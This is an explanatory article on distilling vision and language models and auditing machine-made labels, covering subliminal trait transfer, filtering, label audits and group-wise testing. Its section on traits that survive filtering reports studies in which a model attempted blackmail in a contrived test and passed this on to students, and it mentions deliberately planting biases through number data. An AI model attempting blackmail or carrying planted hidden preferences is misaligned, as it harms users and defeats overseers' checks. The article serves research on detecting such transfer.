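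### Why the cause is still open

Several findings suggest that the teacher caused the unfinished answers. On the 109 test problems that the teacher left unfinished, on-policy training lowered the share that students finished from 35% to 20%. On the other 391, it raised the share from 73% to 75%. But the teacher and students could both have failed to finish the same problems because those problems were hard, so the overlap doesn't prove that the teacher was the cause.

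Yang and colleagues also had the teacher take over the students' attempts after 256 tokens and gave it 512 more to finish them. It finished only 16% of the attempts that the on-policy students had failed to finish, compared with about 80% of those the students had finished. Throughout the failed attempts, the teacher's probability of stopping stayed below 0.001. Telling the teacher to avoid repetition and commit to an answer made no clear difference. Giving it the correct answer made things worse, apparently because it often went back to re-examine earlier steps.

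*OPD-Aha* (2026) describes a similar weakness with visual mistakes. Even when the teacher gets extra visual evidence, such as an enlarged view of the relevant part of the picture, the student's mistaken opening can influence it more than that evidence does, so the teacher fails to correct the student where correction is most needed. If the student has written that a man is sitting on a couch that is actually empty, the teacher may well go on to describe the man. Better supervision may not be enough either, since *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) found that the student's own visual perception remained a bottleneck.

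The formula for the loss offers another possible explanation. Let p be the student's probability of stopping and q the teacher's. The gradient for the student's stopping logit is

p · ( ln(p/q) − D )

which is tiny when p is tiny. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, and the only alternative is to continue, the gradient is about −0.007. Swapping the two models' roles in the loss makes it p − q, or −0.499, about 70 times as large. Yang and colleagues tried that version, and the students still finished only 60% of the problems. They also tried giving every attempt equal weight, because unfinished ones supplied about three quarters of the tokens, and learning only from attempts that ended. Neither restored the lost ability.

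That leaves the teacher's tendency to keep going as the most likely remaining cause, but the researchers didn't record the students' own stopping probabilities on the failed attempts, so they can't tell whether training made the students more or less likely to stop. They also used the same teacher for both methods on Geometry3K. The teacher was reliable on ChartQA, but that is a different task with shorter answers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. Repeating the on-policy training on the same geometry problems, with a teacher trained to finish from the students' failed attempts, would settle the question. Yang and colleagues had hoped to get the teacher to do this by changing its prompt, but no prompt clearly worked, so they didn't run the experiment.

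## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

A teacher can pass on a trait even when every answer it gives is valid and none of them mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this for language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. Researchers give the teacher a standing instruction that it loves cats.
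2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student trains on the remaining numbers and never sees the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model that prefers cats can pass this preference to a student model through training data made up only of numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often says "cat". The teacher and student start as copies of the same pretrained model, called their base model. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer through numbers when the base models differed.

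The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they retrained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Full retraining produced strong transfer too when they used 500,000 sequences, although Nief and colleagues had concluded that LoRA causes the effect. The test prompt also affects the result. One of Nief and colleagues' students named wolves in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

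### Pandas from counting shapes

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this also happens in models that take images. They trained a teacher model on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs, with questions such as which image it would use as a logo. To give the teacher a preference for pandas, they always made the panda the training answer. They trained a control teacher on the same pairs and questions, but with the panda as the answer only half the time.

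Both teachers then received pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. For each picture, they had to count the shapes and write eight random two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes. For one picture of four shapes, a biased teacher and its control both wrote lists with no apparent reference to an animal. The biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32, and the control wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32.

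The researchers kept an example only if both teachers had counted correctly and every number was in range. The two datasets therefore had the same 8,000 pictures and differed only in the numbers. One student was trained on the biased teacher's numbers, and a control student was trained on the control teacher's. Both students started from the teachers' base model. In the test, each student chose 1,200 times among six photographs, one of each animal.

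In the strongest case, the biased teacher's student chose the panda 40.42% of the time and the control student 30.50%, a difference of 9.92 percentage points. Random choice would give 16.7%, so comparing the biased teacher's student with chance instead of with the control would put the effect at about 24 points. The teacher chose the panda every time, so its student acquired only a small part of the preference.

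The researchers tested six animals on four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They had the teacher write the numbers in two ways, by always taking the most probable one and by drawing at random according to its probabilities. The table gives some of the larger differences between biased and control students, in percentage points.

| Model | Animal | Most probable number | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
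| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Panda | +9.92 | +1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Lion | +5.67 | +5.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Dolphin | +3.25 | +6.00 |

The headline difference of about 10 points is the largest among 48 such comparisons. Its 95% confidence interval, 7.83 to 12.08, comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't cover the variation between repeated training runs, which may be considerable. When the researchers repeated the panda test but trained only the first layer of the students' language model, the biased teacher's student chose pandas 2.58 points less often than the control student, again with an interval that excluded zero. I would be cautious about any single difference of two or three points.

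That caution applies to most of the results on faces. Hatami and colleagues trained teachers to prefer portraits with a beard, glasses, headwear, an open mouth or a lot of hair. In the smallest model, the students' preferences rose by 1.33 to 3.50 points, and some of the intervals included zero.

The panda effect grew from 3.17 points with 512 examples to 9.92 with 8,000, but other combinations of model and animal showed no steady rise. The larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

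The students' wording changed as well. The researchers asked the models to explain their choices, removed the animal names from the explanations, and scored how many words each student's explanation shared with the teacher's. On 334 questions where all three models chose the same picture, the biased teacher's student scored 14.45 out of 100 and the control student scored 8.82. Both scores are low, but the gap shows that the student picked up something from the numbers besides the choice of animal.

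### Why the student drifts towards its teacher

Hatami and colleagues explain the transfer by what training does to a model's weights. Let t be the change that turned the base model into the biased teacher, and d the change that training on the numbers makes to the student. Each is a list with one entry per weight. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖d‖² − 2 d · t

where d · t multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If d · t is positive and the student's step is small enough, the student moves closer to the teacher, whatever the training data were about.

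There is a good reason to expect d · t to be positive. The teacher's numbers differ from the base model's only because of t. Let J be the table of how strongly each output on the shapes task responds to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about J t. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's then changes the student's weights by

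d = η · Jᵀ J t

where η is the step size. This makes d · t equal to η · ‖J t‖², which can't be negative.

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the first mainly affects the numbers the model generates. The second mainly affects which animal it picks, but also affects the numbers a quarter as strongly as the first does. Training the teacher to prefer pandas changed its weights by t = (1, 2). One step of training on the teacher's numbers might change the student's weights by d = (0.4, 0.1), which reduces its squared distance from the teacher from 5 to 3.97. If training continued until the student matched the teacher's numbers exactly, the student's total change would be about (1.41, 0.35), which includes 18% of the teacher's change in the second weight.

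Even if the argument holds, the preference itself may not rise. If raising the second weight pushed the numbers the other way, training would still bring the student closer to the teacher overall, mostly through the first weight, but it would lower the panda weight. This may partly explain why the results vary so much between animals and models.

### When the base models differ

The calculation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In a student with a different base model, the second weight might affect how the student reads charts, so fitting the numbers could change its chart reading instead. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning in this sense requires both models to have the same internal structures linking a bias to small shifts in output, because otherwise the student can't recover the bias from the shifts.

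Most experiments fit this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between the language models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters transfers. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got better at counting letters when the two shared a base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

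Traits can also pass between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is far weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small language models on numbers and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students did, with a median rise of 35.3 points over the matched control. When teacher and student had different architectures, 14% did, which is still more than chance would produce, and the median rise was 2.5 points.

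Soft labels carry a preference across models more easily. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which students write ordinary text and the teacher scores it. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The text mentioned no bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for "bear" at every position. In a simplified version of this training, removing animal names from the loss almost eliminated transfer from a small model to a larger one. A developer who distils with soft labels can therefore pass on a preference that no one could find by reading the training text.

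### Traits that survive filtering

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced three unwanted traits in the language model Gemini 3 Flash. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, attempted blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when users repeatedly said it was wrong.

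The researchers trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, taken from before its fine-tuning, on the same 10,000 general prompts with answers from different teacher models. Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed the date confusion and the blackmail, while those trained on the answers that came with the prompts, which other companies' models had written, did not. Distress hardly depended on the teacher. The students scored even higher than their teachers on blackmail.

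They then tried to remove the traits by filtering. Deleting the 734 prompts on which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on date confusion, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with the other models' answers eliminated it. They got the same results for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found similar results with other models. A student model trained on answers from Google's Gemma 4 attempted blackmail in 25.8% of tests, up from 4.7% before training. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%, but rewriting their answers with a better-behaved model cut it to 8.7%.

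Deletion probably fails because the student then has no example of how to behave in those situations and extrapolates from the teacher's other answers. A replacement answer teaches it a different behavior. If this carries over to images, a robot company that finds bad labels for cyclists at dusk should correct the labels instead of dropping the photographs.

Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. That seems right to me, at least for the main effect. A teacher model's habits can show in many more ways in full written answers than in lists of numbers, and a willingness to role-play can show in answers that have nothing to do with blackmail. The filters miss the mild examples even though they remove the obvious ones.

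### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, looked for a similar transfer and didn't find it. They work at CTGT, which builds specialised models for regulated industries. Their teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens topics sensitive to the Chinese government. They trained their student, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, only on financial reasoning.

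To measure censorship, they wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with one about a comparable event elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Comparing the two scores in a pair separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss famines. On the 76 most political pairs, the teacher's average gap was 45.45 points. The student's was 0.43 before training and −1.39 after, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

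Conmy tested Chinese censorship too, and it did transfer.

| | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained only | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished assistant |
| Training data | Answers to 20,000 general prompts | Corrections to financial reasoning |
| Test | Share of documented facts the student denied | Gap between paired questions |
| Before training | about 1% | +0.43 |
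| After training | about 35% | −1.39 |

Conmy's 35% is the rate after a filter removed every answer it flagged as sensitive to China, only four in 20,000. Adding 660 honestly answered questions about China lowered the rate to about 5%.

In the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, Gorlla attributes CTGT's result partly to the different base models. But Conmy's teacher and student also had different base models, so that can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments differed far more in their training data. CTGT's method inserted a hint where the student made a mistake and trained the student on roughly the next 100 tokens. A reader in the same thread quoted the company's report as listing 220 training prompts and 176 training examples. That is very little data, and discounted cash-flow calculations would reveal little about how a teacher handles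 politics. Conmy's general prompts may well have included some political ones that the filter didn't count as about China.

The students' earlier training could also matter. GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer political questions, and nothing in the finance data trained it to answer them differently. A model with only pretraining has no settled way of answering them, so it may pick one up from its new training data. Training both students on both datasets would show which difference matters most. CTGT's result is reassuring for a company that wants a narrow skill from a teacher it doesn't fully trust, but it is weak evidence about students that learn general conversation from such a teacher.

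### How much this matters for labelling images

Subliminal learning has little opportunity to occur in ordinary automated labelling. The delivery robot's detector learns boxes and class names from a teacher with a different architecture and unrelated starting weights, so the parameter argument doesn't apply. Even with a shared base model, Hatami and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter students still identified a named animal at least 99.8% of the time in the tests with randomly drawn numbers. Their answers changed on questions with no right answer, which a detector is never asked. Direct label errors are a much bigger problem, as when the small detector failed to learn riders from YOLO-World's labels.

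The risk is higher when teacher and student are copies of one open model. A developer might fine-tune one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to write captions in a house style, then train a fresh copy on those captions. The second copy could pick up any preference the first acquired during fine-tuning, even if no caption shows it. Hatami and colleagues trained their teacher models until the models chose the target almost every time, so a weaker, accidental bias would probably transfer less. Nobody has measured this in vision-language models. Someone could also plant a bias deliberately this way.

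Conmy's results show that students that learn to write general answers can pick up a teacher's traits even when their base model differs from the teacher's. For these students, and for those that share the teacher's base model, developers need to compare the finished student with a control student as well as inspect the training data.

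## Checking the labels before training

Developers can find many of a teacher's systematic errors before a student learns them. They do this with an audit, in which people label a sample of the photographs and the developers compare those labels with the teacher's. It has five steps:

1. List the classes and groups that matter.
2. Draw a separate random sample of photographs for each one, known as a stratified sample.
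3. Have people label the sample without seeing the teacher's answers.
4. Compare the teacher's error rates between groups.
5. Correct or redo the labels wherever the error rate is too high.

The list of groups comes first because an audit gives no error rate for a group that nobody named. The robot company might start with adults on foot, children on foot, wheelchair users, cyclists, dogs and traffic cones. Splitting each into day and night gives 12 groups. Adding two likely weak spots, cargo bikes and cyclists seen from behind at dusk, brings the total to 14.

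### How many photographs to check

The usual formula for the size of a sample is

n = z² · p · (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within 3 points, the company needs 3.84 · 0.1 · 0.9 / 0.0009, or about 384 photographs. For 14 groups that makes about 5,400. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, so 384 video frames of the same cyclist would tell the company little more than one frame.

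A much smaller audit can miss a serious problem. The table shows what the company would learn about a group if 10% of the sampled labels were wrong. The last column gives the chance that a sample of that size contains no errors when the true error rate is 10%.

| Photographs in the group | Errors found | Plausible true error rate (95% interval) | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2–40% | 35% |
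| 30 | 3 | 3–26% | 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 6–17% | almost none |
| 384 | 38 | 7–13% | almost none |

Two people checked 648 images to assess Girrbach and colleagues' labels of LAION-400M. Even that sample would provide only about 46 images per group if it were divided equally among 14 groups.

Comparing the error rates of two groups takes more photographs than measuring the rate of one. If the teacher's error rate is 10% for adults and 15% for children, the company would find a statistically significant difference only a little over half the time with 384 photographs of each group. To find it 80% of the time, the company would need about 680 of each. With 14 groups, there is about an even chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true rate, so a surprising result for one group is a reason to check more photographs of that group.

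### Finding what the teacher missed

A sample of the teacher's boxes can't reveal the objects it missed, although sampling them is convenient because they are already sorted by class. The teacher in the first section drew 80 cyclist boxes, 60 of them right, on photographs that contained 100 cyclists. Reviewers who checked the 80 boxes would correctly report that a quarter were wrong, but they would report the same if the photographs had contained 1,000 cyclists.

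The company therefore has to sample whole photographs, including those in which the teacher found nothing. Suppose it has 100,000 photographs taken at night, and the teacher found a cyclist in 1,000 of them, always correctly. Reviewers check 384 of the other 99,000 and find a cyclist in four. That is an error rate of about 1%, but 1% of 99,000 is about 1,000 photographs, so the teacher probably missed about half of all the photographs with cyclists. This estimate is based on only four errors, so the true number of missed photographs could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,600. For rare objects, the company has to check thousands of photographs or find cyclists without the teacher's help, for example by asking staff to cycle past the robots at night.

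Existing human labels cannot safely replace a new sample. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used datasets. Experts then searched 500 or 600 whole images from each dataset for objects that the old and new labels had missed.

| Dataset | Missed by the original labels | Missed by the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
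| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI (driving scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes (driving scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's figure is so high partly because its makers deliberately left some areas of each image unlabelled. The omissions also varied by class. Re-annotation increased the number of labelled cyclists in KITTI by 42% and more than quadrupled the number of labelled sitting people. Missing boxes were the most common error. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and 254 wrong classes, although some of the missing objects were in crowds that COCO covers with a single box.

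### Labelling without the teacher's answer

People tend to accept a label that is already on the screen. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by having annotators classify the same objects with and without a proposed class. Seeing the proposal raised the share of annotators who chose it by 7.0 percentage points on VOC and 16.8 points on COCO's kitchen objects, but had no such effect on KITTI. If a 16.8-point bias consisted entirely of accepted wrong labels, it would hide most of a 20% error rate. A statistical correction removed only about half of the bias in the two worst cases, so it is better not to show the proposal.

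Their procedure is a good example for the robot company to follow, except for the proposals. Three annotators in turn mark every object of a class with a point, and each adds any that the others missed. Two more draw and check a box around each point. Then at least 11 people choose a class or answer "can't solve", and their answers form a soft label that records how much they disagreed.

This is slow but feasible. On KITTI, an annotator took about 3.5 seconds to search an image for one class, 7.3 seconds to draw or check a box, and 2 seconds to choose a class. At those speeds, the full procedure would take about 370 hours for 5,400 photographs with six classes and five objects in each photograph. At the €4.50 an hour that Penquitt and colleagues paid in India, the work would cost about €1,700. Searching for rare groups would add to both the time and the cost.

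### Correcting the labels

For each group, the company should count missed objects, false boxes, wrong classes and badly placed boxes separately, because these errors need different fixes. If the teacher labels most wheelchair users as cyclists, a better prompt may be enough. If it misses 40% of cyclists at night, people or a different teacher may have to relabel all the night photographs, since correcting only the few hundred in the sample would hardly change the dataset.

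The audited photographs can also help set the confidence threshold for each class. The company should keep some of them out of both training and threshold setting, because it will need unused reference labels to test the student.

Some developers let models make the corrections too. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (Kim, Munsif and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds suspicious COCO labels from unusual patterns in a detector's training loss. It then generates and checks new boxes without human relabelling. The program added more than 200,000 labels for small objects, and detectors trained on the new labels generally did better, especially on carefully labelled test sets. But anything that all the program's models miss will still be absent from the dataset, so the new labels also need an audit.

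### Correcting a statistic

Sometimes the company needs only a number, such as the share of its 200,000 photographs that show a cyclist. It can use prediction-powered inference, which combines all the machine labels with a small human-labelled sample. Suppose the share is 30% according to the machine labels. In a random sample of 1,000 photographs, people find cyclists in 330 and the machine labels show them in 290, so the machine labels underestimate the share by 4 percentage points. Adding those 4 points to the 30% gives a corrected estimate of 34%.

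*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimate = λ · (machine average on the other photographs) + average of (human label − λ · machine label) on the sample

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are biased, because the formula uses the human-labeled sample to estimate the bias and remove it. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one based on the human labels alone.

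The machine labels make the estimate more precise. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 33%, with a margin of 2.9 points. If the machine labels missed 50 of the 330 cyclist photographs and wrongly added 10 others, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R² · 100%, where R is the correlation between human and machine labels. Here R² is 0.75, so the company needs about a quarter as many human labels as it would without machine labels.

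Leaving out the correction is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) also computed intervals from uncorrected machine labels, and in all of its applications the interval missed the true value.

The method corrects a statistic but doesn't change the individual labels. In the example, about 10,000 of the 200,000 photographs still show a cyclist that the labels omit, and the estimate doesn't identify which ones. A student trained on those labels would learn the same errors. The company also needs a separate correction for each group. If the machine labels gave a figure 5 points too high for daytime photographs and 13 points too low for nighttime ones, and half the photographs came from each group, the overall correction would still be 4 points.

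### Deleting labels that don't match their class

Griffin and Corso (2026), in *The Label Imitation Game*, built a program that deletes bad labels automatically. They call it the Turing Test Network, and it compares each proposed label with examples of the same class:

1. CLIP computes an embedding of the part of the photograph inside each box.
2. For each class, the program takes as reference examples up to 1,000 of the labels in which the teacher had the most confidence.
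3. The network compares a candidate label with ten reference examples at a time and gives it a score.
4. The program adds up the scores from several sets of ten and deletes the label if the total favours rejection.

Griffin and Corso trained the network on ordinary classification datasets with 1,303 classes. Each training example had ten pictures from one class and an eleventh that came from the same class half the time. The network never received the class names, so it had to learn to compare pictures. It could then check the boxes in Griffin and colleagues' labelling benchmark without further training.

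The average F1 score rose by 28% for the classes that the teachers had labelled worst, from 0.133 to 0.170, which is still very low. Grounding DINO's labels for chairs improved most, from 0.054 to 0.172, while its labels for trains in driving scenes stayed at 0.002. Across all classes, F1 rose by 4%. Precision rose from 40.0% to 43.6%, but recall fell from 45.3% to 42.6% because the network also deleted some correct labels. A second version, fine-tuned with up to 100 human labels per class, raised F1 for the worst classes by 44%.

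On LVIS, which has 1,203 classes, students trained on the original labels found no objects in the 259 worst-performing classes. After the network had removed labels, a student trained on YOLOE's labels found objects in 27 of those classes, and one trained on YOLO-World's found objects in 10. A student trained on Grounding DINO's labels still found no objects in any of them.

This is good evidence that bad labels had caused part of the loss. The two students in each pair had the same design, photographs and teacher. The network only deletes labels, so it gave the students no new examples of the lost classes. If the photographs had contained too few examples, or the student had been too small, deleting labels would not have helped. Chance differences between training runs may explain a few of the recoveries, since the fine-tuned network made better deletions overall but recovered only 17 classes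 with YOLOE's labels.

False boxes usually do less harm than missing ones, but in these classes they far outnumbered the correct ones. On average the teachers produced 31,402 labels for the 259 classes, and a perfect filter would have kept only 266. With more than 99% of the labels wrong, the student had almost no chance of learning what the objects look like. Recovery was also very limited, with average precision on these classes staying below 0.1 out of 100.

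Deleting labels can't add a box for an object that the teacher missed. On the worst classes in the driving scenes, the students' average precision went from 0.7 to 0.6 with the basic network and to 1.3 with the fine-tuned one. The robot company would still have to add the missing riders another way.

The network also depends on CLIP. If CLIP gives two kinds of object nearly the same embedding, the network has little information to distinguish them. Griffin and Corso also tried relabelling each box according to its nearest neighbours among CLIP embeddings of human-labelled objects, and F1 fell from 0.362 to 0.275. The reference examples are another weak point, because only 64% of them were correct on average. If a teacher confidently labels many wheelchair users as cyclists, the reference set for cyclists will contain wheelchair users, and the network may accept more of these wrong labels.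 Nobody has tested whether the network deletes correct labels more often for some groups of people, which is a concern given the harmful labels that CLIP gave to people with darker skin.

### Searching for suspicious labels

Other programs, called label-error detectors, flag suspicious labels for people to review. They usually run an object detector over the photographs and look for places where its boxes and the labels disagree. Three such methods had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested them on the real errors they had found, and simply ranking the disagreements by the detector's confidence beat all three on every dataset. On COCO this ranking found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its flags were right, so a reviewer would check between two and three flags on average for each error found.

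A second model can do some of the reviewing. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) added errors to KITTI's labels, used a detector to flag suspicious labels, and then asked a vision-language model whether each flagged box was right. The table gives the percentage of flagged errors that each vision-language model caught.

| Model | Wrong class | Badly placed box | Missing box | Box without an object |
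|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96 | 65 | 74 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38 | 14 | 89 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The models also found 39 errors in KITTI that nobody had reported before. Newer models would probably do better, as these date from 2024 and early 2025. But the fine-tuned Llama was tested on the same kinds of artificial error it was trained on, so its scores on real errors may be much lower. The same caution applies to *ClipGrader* (Lu, Bian and Shah, 2025), which fine-tuned CLIP to tell good boxes from bad ones. The model was right 91% of the time on COCO, but most of the bad boxes were correct boxes that a program had shifted or resized at random.

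### Spreading a few human labels

Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets*, spread a small number of human labels to similar objects. Grounding DINO proposes boxes, and a program links each box to those with the most similar embeddings. People check a small share of the boxes, and each answer spreads along the links, getting weaker with distance. The probability of a class for an unchecked box is then

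p(class) = (total weight of answers for that class) / (total weight of all answers)

Suppose answers reach a box with weights of 0.5 for cyclist, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for background. The probability that the box shows a cyclist is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The total weight, 0.8, measures how much evidence there is. If the weights were a hundred times smaller, the probability would still be 62.5%, but the company would know from the low total that nobody had checked anything similar and could send the box to a person.

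On COCO, a student trained this way with human labels for 1% of the images reached an average precision of 40.5, compared with 40.9 for one trained on all the human labels. This result is mostly due to Grounding DINO, whose own labels gave 40.1 after the researchers used the same 1% to adjust its confidence scores.

On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the results depend on whose labels the test uses. Tested on KITTI's original labels, the detector YOLOv8 scored 77.7 after training on human labels and 31.1 after training on the new method's labels, with 10% of the images labelled by people. Klees and colleagues then tested the students on Penquitt and colleagues' new annotations, which don't come from the teacher or the original annotators. The student trained on the original human labels fell to about 22, and the students trained on machine labels did better than those trained on human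 ones. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, human labels gave the best students on both sets of annotations.

The new KITTI annotations include many small and distant objects that the original annotators left out on purpose, and a student trained on the original labels learns to leave them out too. The reversal on KITTI therefore doesn't show that the machine labels are more accurate in general. A company should decide what counts as an object before it compares two sets of labels. The method is also limited to labeling boxes that Grounding DINO has proposed.

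### When the checkers make the same mistakes

A check that uses a second model works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured this in *From Seeing to Reporting* by having three recent models click on the item that an instruction described, using 260 screenshots. They compared each wrong click with a second attempt by the same model and with a click by one of the other two.

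| Model | Wrong clicks | Same mistake on a second attempt | Same mistake by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 8.9% | 83% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 64% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27.3% | 73% | 48% |

Asking the same model twice is therefore a poor check. A different model is much better, but it still repeats 30% to 50% of the mistakes. If the rate for GPT-6.1 held for a dataset with 10,000 wrong labels, the second model would repeat about 3,900 of them.

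Shared errors seem to be even more common for missed objects. Shi and colleagues checked whether the other two models found the objects that GPT-6.1 had missed on all three attempts. In a single attempt, another model found at most 9% of these objects on shop shelves, aerial photographs and pictures for counting, and 18% to 26% on document pages. Klees and colleagues saw a similar pattern with detectors, where adding YOLO-World and OWL-ViT to Grounding DINO raised recall on COCO only from 61.4% to 61.5% and lowered precision from 84.9% to 82.7%.

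Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many language models on two collections of tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, roughly double the study's baseline rates or more. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. These were language tests, so the rates may differ for images.

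Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. On another 600 screenshots, a plain vote among Shi and colleagues' three models was wrong 12.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for a vote among three attempts by GPT-6.1. When a model scored the three candidate clicks and compared the best ones, the error rate fell to 9.3%, or 56 wrong clicks. On 29 of those 56 screenshots, all three models had clicked in almost the same place. A company that has people check only the labels its models disagree on would miss errors like these, so its reviewers also need a random sample of the labels the models agree on.

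## Checking the student before deployment

The most common mistake in testing a student is to use test labels that its teacher made. This usually happens by accident, when a developer has the teacher label every photograph and then sets aside a random tenth of them as the test set. Suppose the task has two classes, the teacher is wrong on 10% of images, and the student agrees with it on 98%. The student then scores 98% on the teacher's labels, but its true accuracy is between 88% and 92%. With only two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's 90% by at most 2 percentage points.

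A test set labeled by the teacher can also rank students in the wrong order. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, a student that copies every label scores 100% but is also right 90% of the time. A student that corrects half of the teacher's mistakes and adds none is right 95% of the time but scores 95%, so a company that goes by the test score will pick the less accurate student. With a detector, the objects that the teacher missed aren't labeled in the test set, so a student that misses them loses no points.

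The test therefore needs reference labels, on photographs that the company has kept out of training.

### Results by group

Say the robot company tests its detector on 1,200 people in reference photographs and gets these results:

| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 400 | 12 | 3% | 2–5% |
| Adults at night | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4–9% |
| Children by day | 350 | 14 | 4% | 2–7% |
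| Children at night | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19–44% |

The overall miss rate is 5.4%. By age alone, it is 4.5% for adults and 7.3% for children, and by time of day alone, it is 3.5% during the day and 8.7% at night. None of these rates shows that the robot misses nearly a third of children at night. The interval for that group is wide because it includes only 50 children, but even its lower end is twice the upper end of any other group's.

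The number of intersections like this one grows quickly, and as in the audit of the labels, one of many small groups can look bad by chance. The company should photograph more people from the worst group and test again on those photographs. It shouldn't drop small groups from the results, because rare groups often have the fewest training examples.

### Photographs of people who described themselves

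Testing the student by group requires knowing who is in the photographs, and labels from a model or a stranger record only how people look. In Sony's FHIBE dataset, the people photographed stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry. They also consented to this use and can withdraw their images at any time. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Of the 27 earlier datasets the researchers reviewed, only four mention consent, and seven well-known ones have been withdrawn by their makers.

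FHIBE has boxes around people and faces, outlines of body parts, and details of the lighting and camera, so developers can use it to test both detectors and models that answer questions. When Xiang and colleagues ran various existing models on it, they confirmed several known biases. They also found some that they say nobody had documented, including worse performance on older people and strong stereotypes linked to pronouns and ancestry in general-purpose models.

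The dataset is still small for studying intersections. Age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together divide it into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. A model that makes no mistakes on nine images could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 30%. The main participants average six images each, so those nine images may show only two people.

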